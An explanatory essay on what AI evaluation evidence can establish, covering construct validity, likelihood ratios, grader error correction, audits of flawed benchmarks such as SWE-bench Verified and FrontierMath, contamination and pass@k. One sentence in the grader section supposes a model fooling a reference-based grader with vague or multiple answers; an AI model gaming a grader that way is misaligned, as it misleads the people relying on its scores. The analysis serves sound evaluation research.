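# What different kinds of evidence can establish about AI systems

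## How an observation comes to support a claim about an AI system

AI evaluation is the practice of testing AI systems and drawing conclusions from what they do. Developers publish test scores with nearly every new model, and researchers rank systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Regulators have begun to rely on these scores too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. The conclusions drawn from a test can be very broad, even though the observations behind them are usually just a list of answers with some marked correct.

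Suppose a tester gives a language model an employment contract and asks whether its termination clause is enforceable, with four answers to choose from. The model picks the answer that matches the answer key. One person concludes that the model got this question right, another that it can reason about employment law, and a third that a research assistant running on the model will write memos good enough for lawyers to use.

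The first conclusion, that the system answered the question correctly, requires little more than an accurate record of the answer and a correct answer key, though some keys contain errors. The claim about employment law covers thousands of questions that nobody asked, so it also requires a reason to think that the system arrived at C in a way that would work on those questions, and not through luck, memory of a published answer or a giveaway in the wording. The software seller's claim requires further evidence, because the multiple-choice question didn't test whether the assistant can find the relevant law in a database or handle real requests with missing facts, or whether a busy lawyer would catch its mistakes.

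Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish criteria from constructs. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract property that cannot be measured directly, such as mathematical reasoning. If a system solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, concluding that it can also solve the textbook's problems is a fairly short step. Concluding that it has expert-level human reasoning is a long one, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, about which Olympiad problems give little information. The wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs. A score that fails to establish reasoning may still be good evidence for a narrower claim.

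### What exactly is under test

Much confusion comes from not specifying what a claim is about. The model is the trained network itself, without the tools and software around it. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loops that lets a model act. In the law firm's assistant, it is the code that sends the lawyer's request to the model, runs the model's database searches and returns the results. The harness is the software that runs a test, hosts the system under test, and records and grades what it does. An example is a script that gives a model 500 multiple-choice questions, extracts the chosen letter from each reply and compares it with the answer key. Usage varies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a vocabulary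 that has changed faster than people's shared understanding of it.

A score describes a model together with the setup in which it was tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a report should specify besides the model's name and version: how the testers accessed the model, its settings, its tools, and its budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or queries. If the tools or the budget change, the old score no longer describes the system in use.

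A system's capabilities are what it would reliably succeed at if it were set to do it and given suitable means, while its propensities are what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, a model may be able to work out a notice period from an employee's dates of service, but tend to make up the dates when they are missing instead of asking for them. Test scores reflect both capability and propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills and little inclination to manipulate, which will do worse on persuasion tasks than its skills suggest. In the paper's experiments on four tendencies, including risk aversion and holding forth on subjects one knows nothing about, systems with similar capabilities performed differently in ways that their tendencies predicted. Measuring a tendency requires a different kind of test.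 Each task in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has a lower and an upper bound, so that too much of a tendency can count against a system as well as too little.

Validity comes in three forms that matter throughout, and a test can have one without the others.

Internal validity is whether a score reflects the tested ability and not a flaw or shortcut in the test. If a history quiz requires answers in a rigid data format, a model can lose marks for formatting errors even when its history is correct. Construct validity is how good a score is as evidence about the property it is said to measure. GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, is decent evidence about grade-school mathematics and much weaker evidence about logical reasoning in general. External validity is whether a result carries over to other tasks, settings or users. The American school competition AIME bans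 calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, and a high score may not predict success on problems with awkward numbers.

### How much one right answer is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on evidence. It is how many times more probable an observation is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. For the contract question, take "the model knows" against "the model guesses". A model that knows will pick C with probability at most 1. A model guessing blindly among four options will pick C with probability 1/4. So

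likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4.

The right answer favours knowledge by at most 4 to 1. A person's new odds are their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone who started at 1 to 9 in favour of knowledge (a 10% chance) moves to at most 4 to 9, or about 31%. Three right answers on independent questions give a ratio of at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which takes the same person to at most 64 to 9, or about 88%.

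The "at most" allows for test-takers who have the skills but still slip. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes for AI evaluation a family of models from educational testing that gives each question a slip probability s (failing despite having the skills) and a guess probability g (succeeding without them). The ratio for a right answer is then (1 − s)/g. With s at 0.1 and g at 0.25, the ratio drops to 3.6, and three right answers yield about 47 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. If the AI system being tested can rule out two of the options on general grounds, g rises to 0.5, and three right answers give only 8 to 1 even with no slips.

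Free-response questions distinguish knowledge from guessing far better than multiple-choice questions do. When the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right one time in a thousand, so a right answer is up to 1,000 times as likely if the system knows the answer as if it guessed blindly. It would take five correct answers in a row on four-option questions to match that ratio. But real guesses aren't blind. If a common faulty method gives the right number one time in twenty, a right answer is at most 20 times as likely to come from a system that knows the answer as from one using that method.

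A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations, so evidence that favours a claim over one alternative does not necessarily favour it over another. If the question and its answer were in the training data, a model that memorised them also picks C with probability close to 1. The likelihood ratio of knowing against remembering is then about 1, and a thousand more questions from the same leaked set would not change it. A similar problem arises when the answers are not independent. If the right option is usually the longest, a system that always picks the longest can get all three questions right, so the ratios for the three questions can't simply be multiplied to give 64.

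The same observations can fit several different claims. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with a classic example from philosophy, Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or is first examined after that date and is blue. Until that date, every green emerald examined fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Similarly, a model's run of right answers on a legal test fits "this model reasons about law", "this model answers questions when someone supplies the text" and "this model recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions predict the same results on every question in the test, but different results on a live research request. More questions of the same kind may not help to tell them apart. That requires observations on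 which their predictions differ, such as answers to fresh questions from a new source or performance on a task where the model must find the text itself.

### From a score to an ability

Evaluators need some basis for the guess and slip rates they use, and for counting each question equally. Jo and Wilson argue from this that a score is always an inference about capability, never a direct reading of it. They say the inference already depends on a theory of what it means to be capable, which evaluators mostly leave unstated.

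Averaging right answers means adopting classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Item response theory instead assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, so success on hard questions counts for more. Cognitive diagnostic models, which allow for slips and guesses, replace the single ability with several skills and are used to estimate which of them a test-taker has mastered.

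The choice of theory can change the conclusions drawn from the same responses. Jo and Wilson ran seven openly available models on eight language tasks, using several rewordings of each question, and analysed the responses under four theories. Averaging and item response theory mostly agreed on how the models ranked. But item response theory gave one Qwen model a lower ability estimate for sarcasm than for word categories, despite equal accuracy on the two tasks, because the sarcasm questions were easier. Estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher under a theory that included world knowledge as a separate skill than under one that didn't, because the first could attribute some errors to missing knowledge.

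A concern specific to AI is that language models' answers shift systematically with wording, settings and context. Theories of human testing treat mistakes as noise, whose effect on the average shrinks as questions are added. But a benchmark typically has one phrasing per question, often from the same few writers, so a bias caused by their style stays in the average however long the test gets.

A developer who only wants to know whether today's version of a model beats yesterday's can use a benchmark as an engineering tool, without a theory of capability. Jo and Wilson rightly grant much of this. But the developer does need such a theory to cite the same score as evidence that the model "reasons". *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that even an explicit statistical model isn't enough, because a word like "reasoning" gets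 its meaning from a web of predicted relations to other capabilities, and a score supports using the word only if those relations hold.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest check in this literature so far of how often the people who build benchmarks do any of this. The check started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model then screened out articles that didn't present a relevant benchmark, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of these. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about what it claimed to measure, what tasks it used, and how it scored them.

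Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were of contested phenomena, such as "harmlessness", that have competing meanings or no clear one. About half the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

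That last figure matters because chance can easily produce a small difference in scores. Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on 200 questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so chance alone would often produce a four-point lead. Readers of the other 84% of articles aren't warned about this. Better statistics would not fix the conceptual problems, however. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) distinguish methodological rigor from the clarity of the concepts and from how well the evidence supports the inferences. A paper can do well on the first and badly on the other two.

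The review's percentages are approximate. A second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, and agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also missed benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. It counts what authors reported, so it doesn't show whether their tests work.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked whether tests with the same label rank models alike, and more alike than tests with different labels do. Capability tests often failed the second condition, with two "reasoning" benchmarks agreeing with each other about as well as either agreed with a "knowledge" benchmark. One test of social bias, BBQ in its accuracy version, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. A high rank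 on a test labelled "reasoning" is therefore weak evidence for reasoning in particular. The capability tests may still be valid, since reasoning and knowledge may really rise together from one model to the next.

### From an ability to a job

Even a secure claim about a model's ability would not fully support the software seller's claim. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. They randomly assigned participants either to get help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a comparison group without one. Although language models by then had near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams, the study concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgment. The researchers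 read 30 of the conversations and found that participants left out or misstated facts and models sometimes gave misleading replies, which partly explains the result (Nature Asia, 2026). The models date from 2024, so the study provides little evidence of how good current ones are at medicine. It is better evidence that high exam scores don't establish how well a model will help the public, because exam questions include the important symptoms that users may leave out.

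Reynolds shows that adding a second study closer to the actual use may still not produce a sound argument, even when both studies are sound. In his example of the legal assistant, suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant text, and lawyers following written instructions catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. These findings don't justify multiplying the 10% error rate by the 1% miss rate to conclude that one memo in a thousand will be defective. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the review study counted only fabricated citations, so neither measured how often the search misses a relevant case. If the search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the remaining citations don't reveal the omission, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both original findings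 remain true.

Reynolds's check is to list five things for each study: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered. If one study differs from the next on any of these, linking them requires further evidence. It isn't enough that both reports use the term "legal tasks".

A chain of evidence can fail even when the descriptions in its links match. Suppose benchmark scores predict how often each of several systems produces a defective draft, and reviewers catch 90% of the defects across all those systems' drafts. If a top-scoring system produces ten defective drafts in a hundred, one should get past review. But the best systems may fail mostly by omission, which reviewers rarely spot, while the weak ones invent citations, which are easy to catch. If reviewers catch only 40% of the top system's defects, six get past review. In Reynolds's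 terms, the chain requires the chance of a final defect given *both* the draft's condition and the system's benchmark score, but the review study estimated it from the draft's condition alone. Using that estimate is safe if the score adds no information about how review will go once the draft's condition is known.

Real vendors have made the first kind of mistake. Reynolds cites companies that advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on authoritative databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) then found that two leading products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

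A firm can avoid relying on a benchmark score by testing the finished product, including the lawyers' review, on its own requests. Reynolds illustrates this with invented numbers. The firm sets a tolerance of 3% defective memos after review and samples 200 requests of each kind. On termination clauses it finds one defective memo. The upper 95% bound on the true rate is 2.35%, which is below the tolerance and so supports that use. When the testers plant irrelevant cases among the search results, two memos (1%) are defective, but the bound rises to 3.11%, so the claim stays unresolved. On questions about reasonable notice, 18 memos are defective and the claim fails. Because the firm tested one product with one score, these results don't show whether the original benchmark score predicted anything, but the firm can make its decision from the local study instead.

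Reynolds concedes that existing validity theory already has room for all of this. The worked numbers show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. In practice, though, developers usually run the benchmark and customers run the trial, so nobody has checked whether the two fit together unless somebody has compared their descriptions line by line.

The same distance between observation and claim opens up, in different places, for each of the main kinds of evidence about AI systems.

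| Kind of evidence | What it observes directly | Claim people most often draw from it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Whether a final output matches a key, passes a set of tests or satisfies a rule | The model has the ability |
| Reasoning trace | The text a model writes before its answer | The model reached its answer this way |
| Tool log | The calls a system made to outside software, and what came back | The system did the task it reported doing |
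| Failed test | No success in these attempts, with this scaffold and budget | The model can't do it |
| Matched-compute comparison | Results of systems that may use the same amount of a stated resource | One method is better than the other |
| Compute multiplier | The compute a baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by what a new method needs | The new method is more efficient in general |
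| Human preference votes | Which of two outputs a person chose | The preferred system is more capable |
| Broad test battery | Scores on many tests, often combined into one number | The system is generally competent |

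## What a correct answer shows

Checking answers takes little effort and leaves less room for the tester's opinion than most other evidence about AI systems. But a reader who concludes from a passed check that the system solved the problem is trusting the task, the answer key and the testing software. Auditors have recently found serious faults in all three, including in benchmarks that leading developers were quoting.

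### From a task to a score

The tester sets a task and the system produces an output. The testing software then extracts an answer from that output, compares it with the answer key and adds the result to a score. An error at any step can make a right answer count as wrong, or a wrong one as right.

Sometimes a good answer is marked wrong because the task is faulty. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, includes one that asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but has no figure. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* that OpenAI's GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing and asked for it. That was about the best reply possible, but the grader marked it wrong because the answer key listed 23. After a mathematician had read the whole set twice, the team edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as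 unsuitable for checking against a fixed answer, many of which asked for a proof.

Limits on output can also affect a model's score. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to the institute's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model that uses up its million tokens without submitting an answer scores zero on the problem, however much progress it made.

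Extracting the answer from a model's reply often takes care. A script that takes the last number as the answer would read "The notice period is 30 days under section 4" as 4. FrontierMath avoids this by making the model submit a short Python function that returns the answer, so no script has to search through prose.

Bugs in scoring code can make AI systems look worse than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples, including a bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

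### Ways of comparing an answer with a key

Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the answer key. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match and 40.7% used it alone. It works well for answers with one natural written form, such as whole numbers, but badly for most answers in ordinary language, which can be phrased correctly in many ways.

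This limits which problems a benchmark can include. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, notes that FrontierMath includes only problems whose answer is an integer or another concrete expression, such as a matrix, and argues that contests with such answers usually require different skills from other contests. A high score on FrontierMath is therefore weaker evidence about a system's ability to solve problems that require a proof.

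Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because the possible answers are supplied, but the options alone can reveal which one is right. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on held-out questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question, compared with 10% for random guessing. MMLU-Pro's makers used a language model to write many of the wrong options, which may have made them easier to tell from the right one.

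This experiment shows that the giveaways exist, but not that models rely on them when tested in the normal way. The same small model scored only 23% before the special training. However, scores do fall when the options are removed. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. On those that made sense without options and had a single right answer, accuracy dropped by more than 20% across the models tested. Part of that drop must occur because recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

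Unit tests, the usual check for code, are small programs that run the submitted code and test whether it behaves as it should. Each problem in SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, comes from an issue that someone reported and fixed in an open-source Python project. The model sees the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch (a proposed change to the code) has to pass tests that fail on the old code, along with tests that check that nothing else has broken.

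A language model can also grade answers, and it does so much more reliably when it is given the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues measured how well different grading methods agreed with a reliable rule-based check on competition mathematics, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it had the reference answer. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without it, and multiple choice scored 0.26. On science and general-knowledge questions, when strong graders had no reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool a grader that has the reference answer by giving vague or multiple answers, which seems a likely weakness once developers start optimising for the score.

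A grader that has the reference answers can still misjudge answers to hard mathematics problems. Ballon and colleagues gave the same answers from five models to two graders, Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini, a newer, general model. Both had the reference answers, but their scores for the same model differed by as much as 12 percentage points on the hardest problems, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first under GPT-5 mini but not under Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge rejected one answer, the formula ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉, where the reference answer was a long sum. The two are equal, but verifying this took two mathematicians, with help from several language models.

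The mathematicians sampled 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Excluding cases where the benchmark was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. That rate applies only to answers on which the graders disagreed, about 8% of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, and the sample contains no information about answers that both graders misgraded. The mathematicians also found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers in the sample. In one case, the key listed four pairs of numbers but missed others, such as (9, 2). GPT-5 gave a complete answer, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key.

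### Correcting for an imperfect checker

If people have measured how often a checker errs, they can correct the score. Let p be the share of the system's work that is really right, s the share of right work that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. The observed pass rate o includes both kinds of accepted work:

o = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (o − f) / (s − f).

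If a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 65% of a system's answers pass, then the share of its answers that are right is p = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60. In a hundred answers, 60 are right, of which 57 pass, and 40 are wrong, of which 8 pass, so the raw score of 65% overstates the system's accuracy by five points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model graders. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect diagnostic test. With the rates above, the raw score is too high for any system that is right less than 80% of the time and too low for any system above that. For example, a system that is right 90% of the time would score 87.5%. An imperfect checker therefore tends to shrink the differences between the scores of weak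 and strong systems.

The same formula applies to multiple-choice tests, where f is the chance of a lucky guess and s is close to 1. Suppose a system scores 70% on a test with ten options per question. If it guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, it knows the answers to about 67% of the questions. If it can use the options alone to answer 41% of the questions it doesn't know correctly, it knows about 49%.

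The correction depends on how accurately s and f are estimated, which requires people to grade a sample by hand. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples (s = 0.9, f = 0.3 and a raw score of 30%), it takes about 200 human-graded answers to make the 95% interval narrower than ten points, even with an unlimited number of machine-graded ones. Dividing by s − f also magnifies errors. A one-point error in the raw score becomes 1.3 points when s − f is 0.75 and 3.3 points when it is 0.3.

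Comparing two models is riskier, because a grader may accept one model's mistakes more often than the other's. Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 57%. The grader accepts 95% of right answers from both models, but it accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, because B's sound more plausible. B's raw score is then about 67%. If a tester measured the grader's error rates on A's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, B would get about 63% and A 60%, so B would wrongly appear to be the better model.

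Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. In biology, with Mistral Large as the grader, s − f was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. In mathematics the estimates held up fairly well. Fiedler advises measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison, which takes some of the labour that the model grader was meant to save.

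### What audits of the checks found

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keep 500 good ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one test imported a function by the name get_annotation, so a patch that solved the problem but used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that fixed three.

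The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently over 64 runs. Tests that reject good work can cause such failures, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit supports a minimum of about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The audit provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass problems with such tests, and OpenAI left out the consistently solved problems.

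In the same post, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation after a further audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), and engineers, five to a task, separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate treats the other 445 tasks as sound, though nobody reviewed them in the same depth, so it would rise if the filter missed any faults. The high fault rate among the flagged tasks is little guide to the rest, because the filter picked tasks that looked faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than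 "broken", so the numbers may be compatible.

A system can pass a task even if the task is broken. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks not to be broken. The top system must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the system may have guessed or remembered details that the prompt left out. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a system's score.

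In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The corrected and removed problems made up 42% of the original set. This percentage describes the whole benchmark because the review wasn't limited to problems that models failed. It doesn't show how far off earlier scores were, since an error affects a score only if it changes how an answer is marked. The percentage also can't be applied to other mathematics benchmarks, although it is worrying that so many errors got past the expert mathematicians who had vetted the problems.

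### Passing the tests and getting merged

Even a sound test may check less than people want to know. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied whether passing SWE-bench Verified means that a project's maintainers would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and decide whether they would merge each one into the project. The researchers didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

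Maintainers are strict and don't always agree, so the study included a baseline of 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. The study reports each model's approval rate as a share of that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scores 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR reports that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

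Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards, which the tests weren't meant to measure. But maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, so some incorrect patches had passed the tests. The error rates in the correction formula therefore depend on what a passing result is taken to show. A test suite may accept few patches that fail to fix the bug but many that a maintainer would reject, which makes it a decent check of whether a patch fixes the bug but a poor check of whether it is ready to merge.

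METR's study counted every patch that failed the automated tests as one the maintainers would reject. As a check, maintainers looked at 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. OpenAI, by contrast, found that many tests reject good patches. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed, while METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a secondary check and weren't a random sample. Twenty-seven issues are also too few to rule out a true rate of 15%.

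METR does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. I still expect some gap to remain as long as the tests don't cover things that maintainers care about, but we can't infer its current size from the 2025 results.

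### Contamination

A model can also pass because the answer was in its training data. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. It is hard to avoid for benchmarks like SWE-bench, whose problems and solutions come from public code that AI developers use for training.

One way to check whether a model was trained on test problems is to ask it to reproduce them. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per problem trying to elicit memorized details from three models by different developers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem description and its official fix from the problem's ID number alone. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled fixes in detail. This is strong evidence that all three were trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

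A tester can help measure the effect of contamination by writing new questions in the same style after the model's training has ended and comparing the scores. Suppose a model gets 85% on 500 published questions and 70% on 50 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the 15-point drop. But the new questions might be harder. To find out, the tester can give both sets to people who have seen neither, or to a model whose training ended before either set appeared. If their scores fall by 12 points, contamination accounts for little of the original drop.

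A tester can also check for memorization by changing the numbers or a condition in a problem so that the published answer becomes wrong. A model that still gives the published answer is probably remembering it. A lower score on its own is weaker evidence of memorization, because the change may have made the arithmetic harder.

Neither of OpenAI's audits reports a comparison of this kind. The closest evidence they offer comes from problems that a system shouldn't be able to solve by skill alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software. Ballon and colleagues found a similar case in Omni-MATH, a problem that asks for the smallest positive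 integer that appears in none of the problem statements at a certain 2023 contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers. GPT-5's correct answer could have been a lucky guess, but luck is a much less likely explanation for solving 31 almost impossible tasks.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect models' exposure to the benchmark. There is good evidence of exposure, but weaker evidence that it explains most of the recent gains, since nobody has measured how the same models score on equally difficult problems they haven't seen.

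### Repeated attempts and small tests

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single attempt may not be representative. Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts, and their names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

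pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a system succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five succeeds (pass@5) is 0.9997, while the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.33. Pass@k is suitable when the user can pick out a correct attempt, as a programmer with a thorough test suite can. An assistant that has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time, with nobody checking, should be measured by pass^k.

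Pass@5 and pass^5 depend heavily on whether repeated attempts at a task are independent. If a system always solves 80% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other 20%, its average success rate, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 0.8. Most real systems fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so testers can't safely calculate either measure from the average score and have to run each task several times.

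Faulty checks distort both measures. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong work, independently each time, a system that never gets a task right still has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Pass^k has the opposite weakness, because one wrongly failed attempt makes the whole set fail. If a flaw in the test ruins one attempt in ten at random, pass^5 falls by about 41%. Kirgis and colleagues found that τ-Bench Airline, where an agent deals with simulated airline customers, had understated the pass^5 of leading agents by nearly 50% because of errors and ambiguities in its tasks.

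A score is also less precise when the test has fewer questions. For n independent questions and a score p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). On 50 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Running the same 50 questions many times reduces the noise from the system's varying answers, but the result still depends on which questions the tester chose.

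Correcting for an imperfect checker makes the interval wider. In the earlier example, the correction changed a raw score of 65% to 60%. On 50 questions, the raw score has a standard error of 6.7 points, and dividing by s − f = 0.75 raises it to 9.0. The 95% interval for the share of work that is actually correct is then about 42% to 78%, assuming the tester knows the checker's error rates exactly.

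## Whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is the right answer from an invalid method. Crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but that fraction is about 0.38. A marker who checks only the final answer would give the pupil full marks for 16/64.

A solution is sound if each written step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Whether the written steps justify the conclusion is a separate question from whether they led the model to its answer. A reader who knows enough mathematics can check soundness from the text alone.

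Mathematicians insist on sound steps partly because a pattern that holds in the first few cases can fail in later ones. If a person marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. The number doubles with each added point up to the fifth, but with six points it is 31 instead of 32.

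### Right answers from unsound solutions

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often right answers come with unsound solutions. The 204 problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and a public collection called OpenMathReasoning. The solutions were written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two openly available models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Graduate students with competition experience read the solutions alongside the official ones, and different experts reviewed each judgment over three rounds.

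Of the 204 problems, 58 ask for a proof and 146 have a final answer. The models answered 117 of the 146 correctly (80.1%) but gave sound solutions to only 58 (39.7%). On the 31 IMO problems with final answers, they got 13 right and gave no sound solutions.

These counts also show that a right answer was weak evidence of soundness. All 58 sound solutions had the right answer, but so did 59 of the 88 unsound ones (67%). A right answer was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely from a sound solution as from an unsound one. Someone who thought a solution had a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to only about 60% after learning that its answer was right.

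The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws, but its results table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers there with *sound* reasoning. The counts (30 of 52) fit the table, so about 42% of those right answers had flawed solutions.

The graders applied a strict standard, counting a whole solution as unsound if it had one unjustified step. Among the flawed solutions, 34.1% relied mainly on guessing, for example by generalizing from a few cases, and 59.8% fell into a broad category of logical fallacies. Some of these may have had the right idea, with a gap that an olympiad marker would penalize only lightly. The models date from early 2025, so the 39.7% can't be used to estimate the rate for current models.

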